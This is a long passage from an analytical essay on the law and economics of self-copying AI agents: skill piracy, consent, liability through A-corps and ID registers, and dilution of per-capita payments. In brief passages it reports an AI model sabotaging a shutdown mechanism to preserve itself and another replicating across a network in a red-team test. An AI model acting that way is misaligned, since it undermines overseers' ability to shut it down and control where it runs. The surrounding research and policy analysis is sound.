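The agent's most valuable asset may be its skill at negotiating freight rates. A rule for dividing the bank account doesn't settle who owns that skill, and each copy has all of it from the start. Customers can therefore get copies A, B and C to underbid one another until the price falls close to the cost of running a copy, which leaves little to repay whoever financed the training.

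Selling the skill itself does more damage than underpricing the work. Suppose A, B and C each expect to earn $100,000 from freight work, and a competitor offers B $120,000 for a complete copy of its know-how. After the sale, each agent can expect to earn only $20,000 from freight. B still gains, because it ends up with $140,000 instead of $100,000, but the family's total falls from $300,000 to $180,000. An investor entitled to a fifth of the agents' freight earnings would receive $12,000 instead of $60,000. A and C can do the same calculation, so each agent has a reason to sell first.

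Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law might have to restrict an instance's right to sell valuable intellectual property that it embodies, so that people still have a reason to pay for training. The copies may need this protection too, since a family of copies can depend for its living on know-how that a single act of piracy would give away. Human employees face comparable limits. For example, an engineer who changes jobs may use her general skill but may not sell her old employer's secrets. This distinction could be harder to apply to an AI, because the skill and the secrets may be in the same file of weights.

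Hanson expects some families to solve the problem themselves by deciding centrally how many copies to make. They could then charge well above the cost of an additional copy until they had recovered the cost of training. Whether this was legal would depend on whether the law treated a family as one company or as many separate sellers, because competition law generally forbids separate sellers to agree on prices but lets a single company set its own.

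Another solution is to have only one seller. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) simulates a market where the original owns the copied skill and licenses it to a temporary process, which has no account and disappears after one task. The study compares this with a market where the copy is a new supplier that owns its skill and keeps its pay, and another where the copy becomes a recognised successor of the original provider. In all three, the copied skill did the same task and left an identical technical trace, so a court could not tell from the trace alone who was entitled to the payment. A search of several areas of law, including licensing, agency and the division of companies, found no complete equivalent of the successor arrangement. The simulation shows that software can apply all three sets of rules, but it does not test their drawbacks.

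Licensing stops the undercutting by giving the copies no property. Strong intellectual property rights could leave even an agent with legal rights almost no property. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) discusses an AI called Orphan whose diagnostic software depends entirely on patents held by the parent that created it. Even if Orphan had its own company, the parent could claim essentially everything the company produced. An agent in that position would have little to lose by breaking the law, and the coexistence proposal relies on agents having something to lose.

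In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi, who works at a company that sells training environments to AI developers, describes an arrangement under which developers would have to persuade their AIs to hand over part of their wages to cover the cost of training and running them. He thinks this would give companies a commercial reason to build AIs that share human goals.

If paying the developer were voluntary, agents that refused would soon outnumber those that agreed, because they could spend more on copying. In the earlier example of self-financed copying, one agent becomes 64 in three years if it and its copies reinvest their whole surplus. If they pay half their surplus to the developer, their number doubles only once a year and reaches eight. A royalty that bound every later copy would stop agents from gaining this advantage by refusing to pay. If the royalty ended once the investor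 had earned a fair return, the agents would eventually keep the full value of their work.

### Consent from copies of one agent

A contract normally gets much of its moral force from both sides' agreement to it. Bostrom and Shulman accept that an AI capable of informed consent should not have to work without giving it. They add that consent may not be enough to protect AIs, even those as capable as a human adult, because an unusually compliant AI could copy itself to meet demand and create what they call "an enormous exploited underclass".

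Suppose a company wants 10,000 workers on a contract that lets it erase their memories every night and forbids them to sue. To hire humans, it would have to improve the terms until the 10,000th most willing person accepted. If it can hire copies, it only has to satisfy the most willing agent and then hire copies of that agent. All 10,000 workers will have consented, even if every other agent in the market refused.

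Hanson illustrates this process with a contract lawyer who agrees to be copied whenever she thinks a copy would find its life worth living. A few such people can fill the profession with their copies and displace many existing lawyers. He expects lenders to speed this up by looking for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", who are the most likely to repay.

AI developers could try to train a compliant agent instead of looking for one. In Filan's 2026 interview *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi says that AIs with rights should be free to refuse tasks. He adds that, all else being equal, someone building an AI to work would not want it to prefer retirement. The right to refuse gives little protection to an agent whose training has removed any wish to refuse.

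The original's consent may not count as the copy's consent. If the original, A, signs the contract, keeps the $90,000 and sends its copy, B, to do the work, A has accepted bad terms on B's behalf. B remembers agreeing, but when it agreed, it could still expect to keep the money. Drawing lots after the copying to decide which agent does the work would give a self-interested original more reason to read the terms carefully, but it would make no difference to an original that didn't mind being exploited.

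Hanson defends these choices by arguing that people who copy themselves many times show that they prefer many poorer copies to one richer self, just as parents accept the expense of children. This defence is reasonable for someone who formed her own preferences and expects to share the hardship, but it is weaker when the employer chose the agent's preferences. Bostrom and Shulman do not think it generally wrong to give an AI particular motivations, but they would avoid creating a mind likely to be miserable, even one that would approve of having been created.

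A compliant AI agent that signs away its earnings and its right to sue has no stake in the legal system, and copying can make such agents the majority. This would be a problem for the coexistence proposal even if the copies felt nothing, because the proposal depends on the incentives those rights create. Employment law already contains protections that workers cannot waive, such as minimum wages and safety rules. To preserve the incentives, legislators would have to make some of an AI's private-law rights unwaivable too, including the rights to sue and to keep part of its earnings.

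## Liability and the registration of many copies as one legal entity

Under the coexistence proposal, an agent that breaks the law can lose the property it has earned. This deters the agent only if losing the property sets back its own goals. Courts can usually ensure this with people by identifying the person who caused the harm. But a copied agent may share its skills, memories and passwords with a thousand others. Any of them could have caused the harm, and some may not mind if another copy loses its property as a result.

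Arbel and colleagues use identical twins, Anna and Betty, to explain the difficulty. Whenever either twin does wrong, everyone blames Anna. If Betty does not care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna gives Betty no reason to stop. Twins who are content as long as either one prospers, like those in the earlier example of hidden assets, are even harder to deter. Anna will give Betty her savings and also confess to anything Betty does. If Betty makes $50,000 from a fraud and the court takes Anna's remaining $20,000, the pair are still $30,000 better off.

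To deter twins who are indifferent to each other, a court has to find out which one acted and punish only that twin, but if the twins share a goal, it has to punish both, whoever acted. In a Brazilian case that Arbel and colleagues mention, a court ordered both of two identical twins to pay child support because a DNA test could not show which was the father and neither would admit to it. Such a rule stops a guilty twin from avoiding liability by staying silent, but it can also make an innocent twin pay for something he could not have prevented. An agent that expects to be held liable for whatever its relatives do gains less from obeying the law itself.

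Copies of AI agents could resemble either pair of twins, and there is only a little evidence about which. In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. The model resisted less often when the prompt mentioned shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Models that had already resisted did so more often when the prompt described the computer as holding their only copy. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. The inference is tentative because small changes in wording can affect a model's behaviour for many other reasons.

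### Finding the human and finding the agent

Arbel and colleagues distinguish thin identity from thick identity. Thin identity links an AI's actions to a human who made, owns or uses it, much as banks must identify their customers. Thick identity sorts AIs into lasting units, each with its own coherent set of goals, so that a court can tell which unit acted and take away something it needs.

Arbel and colleagues disagree with legal scholars who think the law needs to hold only the human responsible. They point out that if a Walmart employee murders people, the law may make Walmart pay, but it also punishes the employee, who knew of the plan and could have prevented the deaths by not carrying it out. An AI agent likewise makes many decisions that its owner never sees. The owner may also be bankrupt, dead or abroad. The legal scholar Noam Kolt, whose work is discussed in *Law at the Speed of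 AI*, adds that if an owner's liability depends on how much control the owner had, an owner can avoid liability by not controlling the agent.

Copying makes both kinds of identity harder to establish, as the rest of the story about the slow internet connection shows. Three months after the agent and its seventeen copies finish their work, the FBI visits the householder, whose home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The small models that searched for access points no longer exist. A mapping service blames data from its users. The agent that approved the connection identified itself only by a model name and build number, and nobody claims it.

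Grouping the agents involved in a harm by model would not show who was responsible. Copies with the same weights can have different goals because they received different instructions, and models from competing companies can share a goal. An operator may also replace an agent's weights, instructions and memories one at a time, until nothing remains of the version that caused the harm. An agent's behaviour is an unreliable guide to its goals, because two agents can do the same thing for different reasons. Researchers cannot reliably read an agent's goals from its weights either.

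### How an A-corp would work

With an A-corp, courts would not have to determine which copy acted, because the company would be responsible for everything any AI did with the company's credentials.

A human owner first registers the company and discloses who owns it. Any later sale of the company takes effect only once the register records it. The register also publishes a public key, a code that lets anyone check the company's digital signatures. The owner gives an AI manager the matching private key, which produces those signatures. Any AI that holds the private key can spend the company's money, sign its contracts and settle its lawsuits.

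The manager can delegate some of this power by issuing tokens, digital permits that limit what the holder may do and for how long. In the householder's case, Arbel and colleagues imagine that the agent runs "Personal Assistant A-corp #47291" and gives each of its seventeen copies a token. Copy 1 may inspect the network settings but not change them. Copy 5 may look into optimisation services but needs permission to spend money on them. Copy 12 may make purchases of up to $100. Another company's model might get a token that only lets it read the settings and give advice.

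If copy 12 tries to buy a $150 router, the shop's software checks the token and refuses the sale. If it buys an $80 router instead, the purchase binds the company. The shop does not need to know whether copies 1 and 12 are the same agent, or whether either will exist tomorrow. Every signed act also leaves a record, so investigators could find the token that authorised the connection to the contractor's network, trace it to the manager's key and identify the owner.

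A victim can sue the A-corp and collect up to the value of its assets. The company cannot escape liability by blaming a copy that misused its token, because the law recognises no separate agent to blame. The owner normally loses only the money invested in the company. Courts could make the owner pay more if the owner ordered the wrongdoing, committed fraud, mixed personal money with the company's or left it with too little capital. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability partly because it would encourage people to use A-corps, but they would accept unlimited liability if it proved necessary in practice.

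If an agent in charge of an A-corp copies its whole memory, including the private key, the copy becomes a second manager that can empty the account. An agent that does not trust its copy can leave out the key and issue a token instead.

Arbel and colleagues think the law would eventually have to make A-corps compulsory for agents that deal with the public, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car can't refuse to deal with an unregistered agent the way a customer can. Agents would have to present credentials for every transaction, and businesses that failed to check them could share the liability.

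### Whether scarce resources would produce coherent goals

The most ambitious claim for the A-corp is that it would provide thick identity without anyone having to inspect an AI's goals. An AI needs money and computing power whatever its goals are, and the A-corp holds both. A manager that gave full control to an AI with different goals would risk losing these resources, so it has a reason to share the private key only with AIs it trusts to share its goals, and to give the others tokens that grant only limited access.

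If a manager has a goal that any copy can fulfil, it can safely share the key with an exact copy. If its goal refers specifically to itself, the two will compete for the company's money. Copies with different instructions can also conflict. Arbel and colleagues imagine one copy told to book a flight to Istanbul and another told to book one to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul copy holds the key, it might let the other compare prices for the ride to the airport, and give it more power only as trust grew.

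Some companies' managers will trust the wrong AI, and Arbel and colleagues expect market selection to eliminate those companies. If two AIs with conflicting goals both have full control of a company, each has a reason to spend the company's money before the other does, and the company soon cannot pay for the computing power it runs on. The companies that survive will mostly be those whose managers share goals, so a fine will give the whole group a reason to obey the law.

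Human companies offer some support for this argument, since founders look for partners who share their aims, and they limit what junior staff can sign. However, companies can survive for decades with feuding departments if customers keep paying. Selection works by letting companies fail, and a company that has squandered its assets cannot compensate the people it harmed. Selection also has little effect on an agent that sets up a company for a single fraud and then abandons it.

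Human ownership weakens the incentive further. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that if the AI manager's goals differ from the owner's, the owner can take the company's money as dividends and close it down. A fine might then take money the AI could never have used, and so deter the owner more than the AI. They suggest that an owner might let a successful manager spend part of the assets on its own goals, as a kind of salary. But the owner could withdraw this permission, and the coexistence proposal is meant to free AIs from that kind of insecurity.

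### One agent behind many companies

Even if every A-corp had coherent goals, many A-corps could have the same goals. An agent could put each of its copies in charge of a separate company, and those companies would behave like the twins who share a goal.

Splitting up this way can be very profitable. Suppose a copy family has $2 million and can take jobs that each earn $10,000 but have a one-in-ten chance of causing $1 million of damage, and that registering a company costs $500.

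| | One company with $2 million | One of 1,000 companies with $2,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings from a job | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Most it can lose in an accident | $1,000,000 | $12,000 (its capital and earnings) |
| Average loss per job | $100,000 | $1,200 |
| Registration cost | Already paid | $500 |
| Worth taking the job? | No | Yes |

If each of the thousand companies took one job, together they would earn $10 million and cause about $100 million of damage. The hundred or so companies that had accidents would pay their victims $1.2 million in total. After $500,000 in registration costs, the copy family would keep $8.3 million.

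In a footnote, Arbel and colleagues say they expect the cost of registering and funding each A-corp to discourage agents from creating large numbers of them. They add that running so many would interfere with ordinary business, and point out that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers.

Whether these costs are high enough depends on what the agent stands to gain. A company does better to refuse the job if

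F + p(K + G) > G,

where F is the registration fee, K the company's capital, G its earnings from the job and p the chance of an accident. With $2,000 of capital, the fee would have to exceed $8,800 to deter the company. With a $500 fee, the capital would have to exceed $85,000. Arbel and colleagues name no minimum for either.

An $85,000 minimum would prevent these jobs, but it would also make A-corps unaffordable for a householder who wants an assistant to make $100 purchases. It would be far too low for rarer disasters. A job with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $100 million of damage would have the same average damage, but the company would refuse it only if it had at least about $9.5 million of capital. Lynn LoPucki, a law professor who wants to ban companies run by algorithms, has also raised the concern that companies might register wherever the rules were weakest. Arbel and colleagues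 answer that governments could impose requirements at chokepoints such as access to American markets and computing power.

The comparison with AT&T is not reassuring either, because some human owners do split their businesses to limit liability. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a 1966 case that Arbel and colleagues cite, a pedestrian injured by a New York taxi sued a man who held his fleet through ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court ruled that this arrangement alone did not make him personally liable. Splitting up a human business creates extra work for managers and accountants. Copies that shared a goal could do that work cheaply and would have less need to guard against one another. The rule that every A-corp must have a human owner would slow them down, but one person can own many companies, and an agent with money could pay people to act as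 owners in name only.

*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on legal personality for AI, says corporate law already struggles with the moral hazard of limited liability, where owners take greater risks because they do not bear the full loss. It warns that new legal entities could produce "responsibility without retribution". Arbel and colleagues want courts to be quicker to hold owners personally liable, since new entities are so easy to create. That would let a court collect from an owner who had arranged the scheme, but not from the other companies in the copy family. To collect from those companies, the court would have to find that they all served one goal, which raises the problem of thick identity that the A-corp was supposed to avoid.

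Compulsory insurance would remove more of the advantage of splitting. If every company had to insure against the full $1 million of damage, the insurer would have to charge about $100,000 per job, whichever company did it. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a similar proposal by the law professor Kevin Werbach, whose registration scheme would require a surety bond at its highest tier. The bond guarantees payment if the responsible party does not pay. Insurers could assess a new company from the record of other agents with the same weights. But a single fault in those weights could cause thousands of copies to fail on the same day, and insurers find such simultaneous losses hard to cover.

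Customers could also avoid companies with few assets and no history. In his interview with Salib, Filan argues that reputation can support a good deal of small-scale trade without courts. Salib replies that reputation works best among parties who know each other or trade repeatedly. An agent that opens a new company after every fraud escapes its bad reputation, so customers would have to be suspicious of all new companies, including honest ones.

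### Identifiers and registers for individual copies

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose giving each instance an identifier instead of forming a company for a group of them. The ID would contain or link to information such as past incidents and the instances it descends from. They imagine a user who tells an agent to run a telephone scam. The agent starts many sub-agents, some of them with other AI providers, and each sub-agent's ID links back to the original agent. When victims complain, the police use the telephone company's records to find the sub-agents, then follow the links to the original agent and its user.

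The links suit copied agents well because they record descent. If a user splits a conversation into two branches and continues both, Chan and colleagues would give each branch its own ID and link both to their common ancestor. They tentatively suggest that a saved instance should keep its old ID when a user reloads it. This works for one reloaded instance, but if an operator loaded the same saved agent on three machines, all three copies would share an ID. The copies would need separate IDs, as branches do.

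IDs mainly help with thin identity. A link between two instances does not show whether they share a goal, and an ID does not provide money to compensate a victim. Users can also break the links, for example by pasting an old session into a new one. Providers could look for similarities between a user's sessions, but Chan and colleagues think such invasive checks may be appropriate only where the stakes are high. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that criminals could steal IDs or use them to target particular agents. For now, Chan and colleagues recommend only limited trials, in which agents without IDs could still use services, perhaps at a slower rate.

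*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a stricter scheme, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which would require agents to be registered before they could take part in the economy. Every agent would have an entry tied to a responsible person or company. Each copy would need its own entry, listed under its creator's, before it first acted. The responsible party would decide in advance whether the agent could copy itself, for what purpose, how many times and on which hardware. By contrast, the European Union's database of high-risk AI systems lists systems and their providers, not individual copies.

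No copy could have wider powers than its creator. If a freight agent had a spending limit of $50,000, each of its ten copies could have a limit of at most $50,000. Together the copies could still spend $500,000, so AULA would also set limits for the group. A copy that needed approval for an unusual act would have to get it from the responsible person, not from the agent that created it. If requests arrived faster than an agreed rate, the software could suspend further copying until the person had reviewed them.

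Cancelling an agent's credential would also cancel those of all its descendants, a penalty that suits copies with a shared goal. But cancelling only one copy's credential would leave its creator and siblings running, so an agent could assign a crime to a copy it was willing to lose. Financial penalties would fall on the responsible person, because AULA treats agents as property rather than as owners. The scheme's effect on harm is unknown because its designers have not yet run the simulations meant to measure it. Most of the designers work for a company that has applied for patents on the scheme.

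If 100 million agents were running at any given time and each lasted an hour, a register of copies would have to add 2.4 billion entries a day. Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates for websites, already answers more than 4 billion status requests a day, according to Arbel and colleagues. Creating an entry takes more work than answering a request, but volume alone probably does not rule out such a register.

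Combining such a register with A-corps would help with the problem of thinly funded companies. If every A-corp had to list the agents that ran it, a court could see that copies of one agent controlled all thousand companies in the example. Common descent would not prove a common goal, because copies can diverge, but the court could presume that recent copies shared a goal unless a company showed that it dealt with the other companies as it would with unrelated ones.

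Neither scheme can stop someone from running a downloadable model without registering it. Both rely on banks, cloud providers and other businesses to refuse unregistered agents, which would make it hard for such agents to rent hardware. Refusal has less effect on an agent that can break into other people's computers. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites an October 2026 study by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team in which an openly available model spread to every machine on an eight-machine network in four of five trials. The researchers made the break-in trivially easy, so the study mainly tested whether the model could set itself up on new machines once it got in. An agent that spread this way would have no company for a court to fine and no credential to cancel.

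## Equal payments per person when recipients can be copied

A register of copies would help courts trace harms, but it would not limit what a government owed to agents with a right to public benefits. Some benefits are per-capita entitlements, which go in equal shares to every recognised person. The best-known example is a basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) lists Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among its supporters. A basic income could support people who lost their jobs to AI, but if AI agents also qualified, every new copy would reduce everyone else's share.

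### How copying dilutes a payment

If a government divides a fund equally each year,

payment per head = fund ÷ (humans + recognised copies).

A fund of $4.08 trillion pays $12,000 each to 340 million people, about the population of the United States. With ten recognised copies for every human, the same fund is split among 3.74 billion recipients, who get about $1,090 each. Epoch AI calculated that one group of existing Nvidia chips could run up to 170 million agents. If all of those qualified, each person would receive $8,000.

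A copy's payment might go to its owner or to the agent that made it. Whoever collects it gains by adding copies as long as the payment exceeds the cost of running a copy. Each new copy lowers the payment slightly for everyone, but a collector with few copies bears almost none of that loss. The number of copies therefore grows until the payment equals the running cost. If a copy costs $100 a year to run, the fund supports about 40 billion copies. Each human then receives $100, and humans together receive less than 1 per cent of the fund.

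A single copy family that collected every copy's payment would stop copying earlier, because each new copy would reduce the payments to its existing copies. In this example, it would make the most money with about ten copies per human and would then receive roughly nine tenths of the fund.

A copy made to collect a payment does not have to work, so it can run slowly. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel points out in *New in Draft* that an AI could save money by running its duplicates at a tenth or a hundredth of normal speed. He asks whether they would then deserve only a tenth or a hundredth of the public resources. If the law gave them full shares, a copy that cost $10,000 a year at full speed could qualify for a full share while running at a hundredth of that speed for about $100 a year.

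Schwitzgebel imagines a wealthy AI that makes a million duplicates the day before a census. A waiting period would prevent this, and he mentions seven years, a typical wait for immigrants seeking citizenship, as a possible delay before duplicates could vote. If the same delay applied to payments, a copy that costs $100 a year to run would cost $700 before it became eligible. It would recover that in its first year of eligibility, when it would receive $1,090.

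Working copies could also pay tax into the fund. If each copy pays an amount t every year, the formula becomes

payment per head = (fund + t × copies) ÷ (humans + copies).

As copies multiply, the payment approaches t, the tax each copy pays. Copies that each paid $12,000 in tax would not dilute a $12,000 payment. With ten copies per human, each paying $500, everyone would receive about $1,550. But competition among copies may leave little income to tax. Windfall Trust's *The Missing Institution*, a proposal for a global dividend from AI, warns that today's tax systems rely heavily on workers' incomes and often fail to capture company profits. Revenue could therefore fall just as more people needed support.

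### Equal payments and equal benefits

Shulman and Bostrom show that copying makes two widely accepted principles conflict: public payments should not discriminate, and people should be free to reproduce. They assume that some digital minds would have at least as strong a claim to support as humans. As those minds copied themselves, an equal stipend would fall below what a human needs to live on, toward the smaller amount a digital mind needs.

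Equalizing benefits instead of payments would not necessarily help humans, because the same money might buy far more life for a digital mind. Shulman and Bostrom suppose that the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, a ratio of 120 to 1. At these costs, a government could run a digital mind for a year for the price of supporting a human for three days.

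*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a critique written for Arb Research, argues that equal treatment does not require equal payments. Many countries pay disabled people benefits that others do not receive, and few people consider this unfair. A government could likewise pay humans more because they need more.

The result depends on how the government weighs those needs. Suppose a human needs $12,000 a year and a copy needs $100:

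| How the government divides $4.08 trillion | Payment per human with 3.4 billion copies | Payment per human with 40.8 billion copies |
|---|---|---|
| The same amount for everyone | $1,090 | $99 |
| The same proportion of each recipient's needs | $11,080 | $6,000 |
| As many years of life as possible | $11,000 | Nothing |

Paying everyone the same proportion of their needs protects humans far better than equal payments do. Nobody can profit from an idle copy, because the payment never exceeds the running cost. But it subsidises copies that work. With 40.8 billion copies, the government would pay half of each copy's running cost, so making another copy would be worthwhile if it could earn more than $50 a year. Need is also hard to define for a digital mind, which could use extra hardware to fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year.

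The critique is right that Shulman and Bostrom provide little evidence that digital minds will be cheaper to support than humans. If a copy cost more than $12,000 a year to run, nobody would make one just to collect the payment in the first example. If copies become cheap, though, paying according to need only slows the dilution. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that a government would have to favour humans, restrict copying, or do some of both. Any universal safety net might eventually require limits on reproduction, but Shulman and Bostrom note that copying would make such limits necessary in the short run.

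### Why private-law rights do not dilute payments

The coexistence proposal does not itself create this problem. A new copy with the right to own property owns nothing until someone gives or pays it something. It needs a willing partner to make a contract, and it must have suffered a wrong to bring a tort claim. A thousand new copies with these rights therefore have no automatic claim on the public budget.

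Salib and Goldstein draw a similar distinction when they discuss political rights. On one theory of politics, unlike contracts, these rights mainly move money from one group to another, so granting them to AIs would commit humans to giving AIs a share of government spending. AIs would have as little reason to trust that commitment, or a promised basic income, as a bare right not to be switched off.

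Some opponents of AI personhood fear that it would dilute rights more generally. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, a California Law Review article, reports that the legislative history of the Idaho and Utah bans includes the view that extending personhood beyond humans dilutes human rights. *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy* (Bryson, 2026) opposes legal personhood for any artefact and raises the problem of things that people can manufacture and quickly replicate. The concern about dilution is well founded for equal shares of a fixed fund, but one agent's right to own a bank account does not make anyone else's account smaller. The law could let agents own accounts without giving them shares of the fund. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies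 can take apart to suit different purposes.

Private-law rights do require some public services. Salib and Goldstein say that an AI needs due process of law to enforce its contracts. Copies that sued often would take up judges' time, but courts could charge fees to cover the expense. Free legal aid would bring the problem back, because the number entitled to it would grow with the number of copies.

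Offering legal aid only to the poor would not solve this. If copies start with nothing, every new copy would qualify. If an agent's money is instead split equally with its copies, an agent with $90,000 could make 59 copies and leave each of the 60 with $1,500, which might be low enough to qualify too.

Emergency support could in effect become a basic income, because an agent's most likely emergency is running out of money for hardware. A government that always paid for it would be promising to support every copy indefinitely. Schwitzgebel suggests that duplicates might also apply for healthcare subsidies, unemployment benefits and places at community colleges. He sees a choice between chaos and treating duplicates worse than they seem to deserve.

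### Paying humans only

The simplest response is to pay only humans, so that the number of copies no longer affects the payment. The main objection is that this discriminates against AIs. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2015) argues that some possible AIs would not differ from humans in any morally relevant way, and that being non-human or made by us would not appreciably weaken our duties to them. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans over such AIs would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy.

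One reply is that governments already give more to their own citizens than to foreigners who are poorer and just as deserving. But the law would then have to decide which AIs were citizens. As Schwitzgebel notes, a duplicate without citizenship would not be fully equal to an original who had it.

Another reply is that humans might put one another first because of special ties, just as parents may put their own children first without believing that other children matter less. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that people may have closer ties to an AI assistant or co-worker than to a human stranger on the other side of the world.

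A stronger defence relies on the ease of copying. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively propose that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have equal moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came into existence. They add that equal status does not require equal treatment in every respect. In their earlier paper, they suggest testing a rule by asking whether we would accept it for humans in the same situation. For example, if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a machine, society would probably limit births, because the welfare system would otherwise soon go bankrupt.

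This argument could justify refusing payments to copies that someone can make at will, and it would apply equally to humans who could duplicate themselves. It would not justify excluding an AI that could not be copied.

Uncertainty about whether AIs are persons makes the decision harder. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (Schwitzgebel 2023) describes a choice between sacrificing real human interests for systems that may have no comparable interests and risking a serious wrong to systems that do. Copying makes either mistake worse. At ten copies per human, wrongly including the copies would cut each human's equal share by ten elevenths, while wrongly excluding them would leave 3.4 billion persons without support.

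A government could avoid part of the problem by providing services instead of cash. Trammell and Ho describe proposals for universal basic services that would include food and housing. AI copies would have little use for either, so they would dilute these services much less than a cash payment, as long as they could not resell what they received.

### One payment for each copy family

A government could include AIs but give each copy family a single payment. Shulman and Bostrom similarly suggest that people who duplicated themselves might have to share their voting power with the duplicates. If payments worked the same way, an agent that received $12,000 and made 59 copies would get no extra money. The 60 agents would have $200 each, and families that made no copies would lose nothing.

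The rule requires deciding which AIs belong to the same family. Schwitzgebel observes that an AI could vary its duplicates, at random or deliberately, which would blur the distinction between copying itself and creating someone new. If a minor change could start a new family, collectors would make altered copies instead of exact ones. The number of families would then grow until the payment only just covered the cost of creating and running another.

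A strict definition would prevent this but leave most agents with almost nothing. If the law treated all agents with the same weights as one family, ten million agents running a popular model would share $12,000, or about a tenth of a cent each. This would protect the government's budget, but the payment would not give those agents a safety net.

It also seems unfair to a copy, which did not choose to have 59 relatives. Schwitzgebel thinks half of an original's money should probably go to its duplicate, and he worries about people creating oppressed duplicates of themselves. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that creating an AI may bring extra obligations toward it. That would be a reason to require whoever makes a copy to support it, perhaps by posting a bond in advance.

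### Payments from assets held at a set date

Another possibility is to distribute assets once and let people live on the income. If everyone alive on a certain date received $240,000 in shares that returned 5 per cent a year, each person would have an income of $12,000 a year. Copies made later would have no shares unless someone gave or sold them some. An agent that owned shares could divide them among its copies without reducing anyone else's income.

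Trammell and Ho do not discuss copying, but their comparison of proposals helps show which ones it would affect. Under universal basic capital, people own the assets directly. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns the assets and distributes the returns. If it divides the returns equally among everyone, copies reduce each recipient's payment, as they would with a basic income. Individual ownership avoids this because the assets already have owners.

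The government would have to choose a date before it announced the plan, or owners would rush to make copies in time to claim shares. Children born after that date would also receive nothing unless relatives or the state provided for them. Giving new shares only to human children would favour humans again, although human births would dilute existing holdings slowly. Some people would sell their shares and spend the money, so Trammell and Ho mention possible limits on sales.

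Owning assets may also be safer than relying on a yearly payment. A shareholder can continue to receive dividends even if the company moves abroad, whereas a basic income depends on the government's continuing ability to tax. Trammell and Ho think it may be too pessimistic to fear that governments will stop supporting people once their labour has little value, since developed countries already pay large sums to elderly and disabled people.

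This is probably the best of the three responses for protecting human incomes from copying, because it does not require an explicit ban on payments to AIs or a definition of a copy family. Its main weakness is that agents created after the date get no public support, however strong their moral claims.

### A small share of a much larger economy

Shulman and Bostrom also consider how humans and digital minds might divide all resources in the long run. They compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to digital minds that are far better at turning resources into well-being, and a compromise that gives digital minds 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent.

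Someone who wanted the greatest total well-being would find the compromise, which leaves humans 0.01 per cent of resources, about 99.99 per cent as good as giving digital minds everything. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that, from an ordinary human point of view, it might also be more than 90 per cent as good as giving humans everything, because digital minds could make the economy much richer. If total resources grew a millionfold, 0.01 per cent would be a hundred times as much as humanity has today.

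But until resources had grown ten-thousandfold, humans would have less than they do now, so the compromise would not help people who lost their jobs early in the transition. The critique for Arb Research also questions the 90 per cent figure. That figure presumably rests on the assumption that extra wealth does little for people who are already very rich, but Bostrom himself had earlier suggested that advanced technology might offer new and expensive ways to improve human lives.

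A fixed share for humanity would not shrink as copies multiplied, unlike an equal payment per person. Under equal division, humans would together receive less than 0.01 per cent of the total once there were more than 9,999 copies per human. Starting from ten copies per human, that would take only ten doublings.

In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman suggest several minimums, with decreasing confidence: everyone should have access to an extremely good life, each person should have at least one quadrillionth of the accessible universe's resources, and humanity should control a significant fraction of the total, such as 10 per cent. For eight billion people, the second minimum adds up to 0.0008 per cent of the total.

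Any such agreement would have to last after digital minds become much more numerous and capable than humans. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if wars and seizures of property happened at their usual historical rate but on digital timescales, a person would have to survive an implausible number of them in a normal lifetime. In a society running a thousand times faster, an upheaval that now comes once a century would come about every five weeks.

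Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating digital minds so that a large majority have good lives and want to preserve the agreement. These minds would also have to pass that commitment on to any successors they designed. Copying would help, because an exact copy starts with the same motives. Keeping the human share small would also help, because minds that ignored the agreement could spend that share on more copies of themselves, and they would gain much less from 0.01 per cent than from 10 per cent.

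Bostrom and Shulman also discuss "treaty bots", AIs built to enforce an agreement. To ensure that such a bot had no hidden loyalties, the two sides could build it together, or the less capable side could design it and the more capable side could inspect it. Humans would probably be the less capable side. Building it together would fail if humans could not detect a hidden flaw, and designing it themselves would fail if they could not make it capable enough.

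Designing minds to support human privileges also raises a moral problem. Many people would object to parents who genetically engineered a child to be obedient, even if the child later approved. Shulman and Bostrom see two differences in the case of AI. Developers have to give an AI some preferences, since there may be no natural default, and they might be able to avoid the inner conflict that an engineered child could suffer. Neither difference settles whether humans may choose those preferences for their own benefit, but Shulman and Bostrom think the arrangement could be defensible as a practical compromise. They compare it to the support that societies give to minorities with expensive needs, including elderly and disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family.

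## Competition among copies and the fall of wages to running costs

Even if copies never receive a public payment, they can lower people's incomes by competing with them for work. Working copies, like copies made to collect a payment, keep multiplying until each one earns only its running cost, which includes electricity and wear on the hardware. Human wages fall too, because an employer has no reason to pay a person more than a copy charges for the same work.

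Competition among copies that drives wages down to running costs is a form of Malthusian competition. The term comes from the economist Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that the human population tends to grow until workers earn only enough to survive.

### How far wages would fall

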